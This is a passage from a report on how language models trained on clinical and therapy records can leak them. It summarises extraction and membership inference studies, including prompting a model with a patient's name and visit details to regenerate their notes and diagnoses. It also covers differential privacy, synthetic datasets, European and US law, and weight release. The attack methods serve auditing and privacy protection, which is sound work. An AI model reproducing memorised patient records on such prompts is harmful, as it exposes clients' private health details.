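In an extraction test, researchers prompt the model, often with the opening of a training document, and check whether it continues with the original text. Several recent studies count a match only if at least 30 tokens (words or parts of words) in a row are identical. In a membership inference test, researchers already have a document and try to tell whether the model trained on it. This sometimes works because models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on.

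Extraction is worse for a client than membership inference because it gives private text to someone who didn't have it. Membership inference requires the document itself, so anyone who can run the test on a session has probably already read it. The test is more useful for checking companies, for example if a therapist suspects that a vendor trained on transcripts after promising not to.

Predictable text complicates both tests, because a model can complete "I just can't" with "sleep any more" without having trained on that client's session. To avoid this problem, researchers add canaries to the training data, which are made-up secrets the model could only have learned in training, and check whether it can produce them.

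### Clinical notes and coded records

None of the experiments below used therapy transcripts, but some used records that are nearly as private. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on 378,035 family medicine notes about 26,948 patients, with the names left in. They then asked the model to write notes about particular patients, varying how much patient information the prompts included.

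When the prompt contained only public facts, such as age, job and marital status, 4.8% of the generated text matched the patient's real notes, and the model did no better than chance on diagnoses. The researchers then supplied the patient's name, date of birth, visit date, provider and practice, which an appointment reminder might contain. With these details, 95.9% of the generated notes had at least one 30-token run copied from the patient's record, and those notes drew on an average of 2.81 different visits.

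Diagnoses also leaked from the model. Ronaghi and colleagues measured this by AUROC, the chance that a random patient with a condition scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the appointment details, the AUROC was 0.91 for abortion, 0.82 for HIV, 0.78 for bipolar disorder and 0.58 for depression. The average across six conditions was 0.22 lower for similar patients whose notes weren't in the training data, so memorisation accounts for much of the result.

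A client's husband may well have seen an appointment reminder, so relatives are again among the people best able to carry out this attack. But the attack started from the patient's name, so it should work much less well on a model trained on transcripts without names. About 36% of the copied text was standard template wording, which reveals little. Therapy talk contains hardly any templates, so more of the text copied from it would be personal.

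Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned a Llama model to suggest diagnoses by training it further on 10,000 hospital records from Yale. When they prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of a training record, 2.3% of its answers contained a 30-token match. With 500 tokens, 28.2% did, compared with 7.2% for the model before fine-tuning.

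Across 10,000 answers, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 identifiers, including 901 names. The researchers also read 200 answers that overlapped with the records and found 98 sensitive details that don't usually count as identifiers, such as addictions and family relationships. Removing names before training would have left most of these details in the data.

The best counter-evidence on memorisation comes from Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a small model on the histories of 228,508 hospital patients, recorded as codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests instead of prose. The model was at most 0.7 percentage points better at reconstructing later events for patients in the training data than for other patients. Prompts that matched only one patient's history revealed no more about depression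 in the training patients than in other patients.

Stibbe and colleagues also gave each patient a random label, A or B, as a canary in a second copy of the model. The model recovered training patients' labels with an AUROC of 0.549, barely above guessing. When they deliberately overtrained a model on just 1,000 patients, it recovered the labels almost perfectly.

The overtrained model is the more worrying comparison for therapy because therapy datasets are small. The Alexander Street sessions that Chen and colleagues scored come from 37 clients, and the Chinese service behind Wang and colleagues' models had only 4,063 clients. Mandal and colleagues note that small mental health datasets also contain a larger share of rare material, which models are more likely to leak.

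### Repetition, size and length of training

Memorisation generally increases with repetition. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that planted secrets become easier to recover the more often they appear in the training data, and that the timing and surrounding text also matter a great deal. It therefore warns that a low result in one test doesn't show that the risk is low in another.

In the notes Ronaghi and colleagues studied, 37.5% of the copied passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes, probably because doctors paste old text into new notes. Therapy transcripts should have less of this repetition, because clients rarely tell a story twice in the same words.

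In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. Names appeared only in the text the model read, not in the text it learned to write. How often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it.

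The study is relevant to models that score or summarise sessions. The researchers prompted the model with the 50 tokens before a name plus the name's first letter. In one run, the fine-tuned model completed 91 names correctly and the original model completed 25, but each produced only 15 different names. The leak is real but fairly small, and it required an attacker who already had most of the document.

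Larger models usually leak more. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) found that the leakage of identifiers from ordinary prose rose from 4.0% to 12.1% as models grew from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It also found that average scores can look reassuring even when a model reproduces a few documents word for word. A company that reports only an average could therefore miss the few clients whose sessions its model can reproduce.

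Longer training also increases memorisation. One of Li and colleagues' models reached its highest diagnostic accuracy after seven passes through the data, when 7.5% of its answers contained a run of copied text. After ten passes, 11.6% did, and accuracy had fallen. Stopping early helps both privacy and accuracy, but memorisation had already risen by the third or fourth pass. Further training on other material doesn't reliably remove it. In another experiment, a medical model retained up to 87% of its memorised passages after later fine-tuning.

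### How well membership tests work

Researchers usually measure a membership test by the share of training documents it identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of other documents. Random guessing would identify 1%. The older tests in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) identified between 0.3% and 4.6% of the training documents in a healthcare dataset, though some of them identified up to 41% in a set of medical instructions.

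Newer tests do much better. The test in *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) found 42.5% and 38.4% of the clinical notes used to fine-tune two recent small models, but only 5.2% for GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The test in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) found 14.0% of the training documents when allowed one false alarm per thousand documents, compared with 1.8% for an earlier method.

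What a positive result means depends on how likely training was beforehand. If that probability is q, a test that finds 42.5% of members with 1% false alarms gives:

P(in the training data | flagged) = 0.425q / (0.425q + 0.01(1 − q))

A therapist with good reason to suspect a vendor might set q = 0.5, and a positive result would then make it about 98% likely that the vendor had trained on the session. For a session picked at random from a pool in which one in a thousand was used for training, the same result would make that only about 4% likely.

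### Differential privacy

Tests can show that a model leaks, but they can't prove that it doesn't. Differential privacy limits in advance how much any one record can affect the finished model. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Training involves randomness, so the same data can produce many different models. S can be any group of them, such as all the models that would reproduce a particular client's secret. The inequality means that including the client's record can make such a model at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance δ. If ε and δ are both 0, the record makes no difference. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 403 at ε = 6. At ε = 6, including the record could therefore raise the chance of a leak from 1 in 10,000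 to about 4%. This is a worst case, and actual leakage is usually far lower.

Developers train models with differential privacy by limiting how much each record can change the weights at every training step and then adding random noise. A stronger privacy guarantee, meaning a smaller ε, requires more noise.

### What counts as one record

The guarantee protects one record, and the developer decides what a record is. Adelani, Davody and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Guarantees for De-identifying Text Transformations*, applied differential privacy to the replacement of identifiers in dialogue transcripts, where one record is a single word. If the software replaces each identifier with probability p and picks the substitute t with probability π(t), whatever the original was, then:

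ε = max over t of ln[(1 − p + pπ(t)) / (pπ(t))]

Perfect replacement gives ε = 0. The software's recall limits p, so a program that finds 98% of names and picks substitutes from a list of 1,000 equally likely ones has an ε of about 3.1. Even ε = 0 would protect only the words the software is meant to replace, so the choir director's transcript could have an ε of 0 and still describe the stage collapse.

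When training a model on therapy transcripts, treating each session as a separate record is a poor choice if a client has 43 of them. Comparing a dataset that includes this client with one that doesn't requires applying the differential privacy inequality 43 times, so the client's ε is 43 times the session's. A very strict ε of 0.1 per session becomes 4.3 per client, which allows the probability of an output to differ by a factor of about 74, and a δ of 0.00001 grows to about 0.007. An ε of 6 per session becomes 258, which guarantees nothing.

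It is better to treat everything from one client as a single record and cap that client's total influence on the model, but this requires the developer to know which sessions belong together. SimplePractice stores transcripts with no link to the client, which protects people in other ways but would probably rule this out. Szep and colleagues couldn't test patient-level protection because their data wasn't organised by patient. With only 37 clients, the noise needed to hide any one of them would probably swamp what the model learned from the others. If two sisters see therapists at the same clinic, a family secret can appear in both their records, which weakens the privacy guarantee for that secret.

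### What it costs in usefulness

Szep and colleagues compared ordinary and differentially private (ε = 6) fine-tuning of the same small Llama model on three datasets. Each score has a maximum of 1.

| Training data | Measure | Ordinary | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 invented financial documents | Accuracy | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 2,553 pathology reports | F1 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 26,306 discharge summaries | Similarity to the doctor's plan | 0.71 | 0.70 |

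The pathology reports are closest in number to a typical therapy dataset, and they had the worst loss. The discharge summaries lost almost nothing. Over repeated runs on the summaries, private training cut the average number of correctly completed names from about 46 to 27, which is useful but far from eliminating them. With an 8-billion-parameter model, private training did not reduce the average (48 names without it and 50 with it).

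The researchers got better results on the larger model by training it afterwards to prefer answers with the names masked. That cut the 48 names to 3, while the quality score fell from 0.74 to 0.70. However, this method offers no mathematical guarantee, and it needs examples with the identifiers already marked. A client's nicknames and family stories are hard to mark.

### Wholly invented dialogues

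Developers can also train on synthetic sessions instead of real ones, but a dataset labelled synthetic may still be based on real clients' sessions. *PsyDial* (Qiu and Lan, 2025) lists Psych8k as synthetic, although Psych8k's makers used GPT-4's API to derive its 8,187 question-and-answer pairs from 260 recordings of real counselling.

*Cactus* (2024) is a fully synthetic set of 31,577 English dialogues, which language models generated to follow the methods of cognitive behavioural therapy. No client's session went into them, so the remaining risk is that the generating model repeats something from its own training data. The makers filtered the dialogues for realism and specialist content, but this filtering doesn't check for privacy risks.

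The dialogues are also much shorter than real therapy sessions, averaging about 32 utterances compared with about 151 per session in the Alexander Street transcripts that Chen and colleagues analysed. A model trained only on *Cactus* would have little training data from the long, wandering middle of a session.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (2026) presents MindChat, a system that combines invented dialogues, written and corrected by six AI agents, with federated learning. In federated learning, each participant trains on its own computers and shares changes to the weights instead of text. These changes can carry memorised details, as finished weights can, so federated learning needs a further safeguard such as differential privacy. MindChat's training includes additional privacy protection.

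A model fine-tuned on real transcripts can reproduce memorised passages from them when it writes synthetic ones. Researchers have tested for this by planting unique strings, called canaries, in the training data and checking whether they appear in the output.

### Real sessions paraphrased

Xu, Orzechowski and colleagues (2025) built *MentalChat16K*, a dataset that anyone can download, partly from 378 transcripts of a clinical trial of support for people caring for relatives in hospice or palliative care. To protect privacy, they ran a small Mistral model locally instead of using commercial AI services. The model condensed each page of transcript into one question from the caregiver and one answer from the coach. After dropping very short pairs, the team had 6,338, to which they added 9,775 fictional pairs generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

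The team read the paraphrased text and removed names, addresses, financial information and other identifying details. They don't report testing whether anyone could still be identified. The caregivers had consented to take part in the trial, and the research group that ran it agreed to the release. The team doesn't mention the dying relatives, whom these conversations are largely about, when describing consent. When Wen and Li paraphrased their masked interviews, models still identified 46% of the interviewees. Condensing a whole page into one exchange probably removes more detail than paraphrasing does, but nobody has measured how much.

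The result doesn't look much like a session. Its answers are on average more than three times as long as its questions, whereas clients wrote longer messages than counsellors in the real Chinese counselling that Qiu and Lan studied. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing may introduce errors and that splitting up the sessions loses context.

They also fine-tuned seven models on each half of the data. Training on the invented pairs gave the highest average score for six of the seven, but the judges disagreed. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always rated models higher when they were trained on the invented pairs, which its predecessor GPT-3.5 Turbo had written, while Google's Gemini Pro usually rated the ones trained on the real interviews higher. These results don't show that invented sessions are better than real ones.

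### Real sessions masked and rebuilt

Qiu and Lan began with 2,382 text conversations from a Chinese counselling platform and blanked out everything the clients had written. For each conversation, they searched 5,016 public posts for the ones most like the client's problem. GPT-4o then filled in the client's side from a matching post and the counsellor's messages, so OpenAI never received the clients' own words. A further step smoothed out the counsellor's side.

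The model that rebuilt the conversations did receive the counsellors' words, which can reveal private details because counsellors repeat what clients tell them (for example, "So your brother hasn't called since the fire"). Before the rebuilding, Qiu and Lan had two expert counsellors review the counsellors' messages and change names and ages. Experts then compared 500 rebuilt conversations with their originals and found no private content carried over. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 14 of the 2,382 conversations. The experts looked for copied private details and didn't test whether a relative would recognise the client, which is a harder standard.

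| | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Average turns per conversation | 38.7 | 37.8 |
| Topics labelled across all conversations | 18,693 | 17,950 |
| Distinct words used by clients | 41,231 | 21,723 |
| Distinct words used by counsellors | 25,100 | 16,421 |
| Average counsellor message, in characters | 24.3 | 31.1 |

The rebuilt conversations kept their length and most of their topics, but the clients' vocabulary shrank by almost half. They might still be good enough for training a chatbot, but they are unsuitable for studying how depressed people talk because the clients' wording comes from GPT-4o.

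A model trained on the rebuilt dialogues beat one trained on the originals in 59.5% of comparisons. GPT-4o judged the comparisons and agreed fairly well with licensed counsellors (kappa 0.67), but Qiu and Lan found that such judges favour longer answers. Before the smoothing step, which lengthened the counsellors' messages, models trained on the rebuilt text clearly lost to the one trained on the originals. The method is promising, but the judge's preference for longer answers may explain some of the improvement.

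### When European law treats a model as anonymous

The GDPR applies to a trained model only if the model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, because its weights record statistical relationships between fragments of words. The European Data Protection Board took a stricter view that December in Opinion 28/2024, which Ireland's regulator had requested.

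According to the opinion, regulators can't assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if, given the means someone is reasonably likely to use, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model or obtain it through ordinary queries, intentionally or not.

The EDPB expects developers to keep evidence of this, including how they chose and cleaned the data, whether they used methods such as differential privacy, and how the model stood up to extraction and membership inference attacks. It also matters whether the developer publishes the model or restricts it to staff. Ronaghi and colleagues' model would fail this test. A model trained on well-cleaned sessions from thousands of clients might pass, but its developer would have to run the attack tests to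 show it.

If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase the dataset or, in some cases, the model itself. Another company that deploys the model is expected to check how the developer obtained the data. But if the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later use, and the earlier breach doesn't affect whether that use is lawful. Because this gives a therapy company a strong reason to argue that its model is anonymous, regulators have a strong reason to ask for the results of its anonymity tests.

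### US orders to delete models

The FTC has ordered companies such as Everalbum to delete models regardless of what the models had memorised. The best parallel for therapy is the 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The FTC accused the company of collecting data from children through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent. WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any models or algorithms built from that data. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete facial recognition models built from customers' images.

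These orders treat the model as something the company gained by misusing data, so a developer can't avoid one by showing that nobody can extract a client's words from it. They came from settlements, and none involved therapy transcripts. The remedy works only while the company controls the model, because an order can't remove copies that other people have already downloaded.

### Who releases the weights

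Data custodians and researchers are inconsistent about releasing models trained on sensitive data. Szep and colleagues did not publish the weights they fine-tuned on hospital records, and Li and colleagues released only models trained on public datasets. In their review, Mandal and colleagues treat the risk of leakage as a reason not to release any weights trained on mental health data.

PhysioNet distributes Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained partly on PhysioNet's hospital records, only to approved researchers who accept its data terms. This restriction looks justified, because when Li and colleagues prompted Me-LLaMA with the openings of notes from those records, 15.3% of its answers contained 30 consecutive tokens copied from the notes, compared with 0.1% for the Llama 2 baseline.

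Qiu and Lan report that the counselling platform behind *PsyDial* hasn't made its original conversations fully public because of clients' privacy, but that a model fine-tuned on them is available. Releasing the model is defensible if someone first tested how much of the conversations it can reproduce. Custodians could require this test before release, with results for the worst-affected clients as well as the average, and keep the weights under the same access rules as the transcripts until the model passes.
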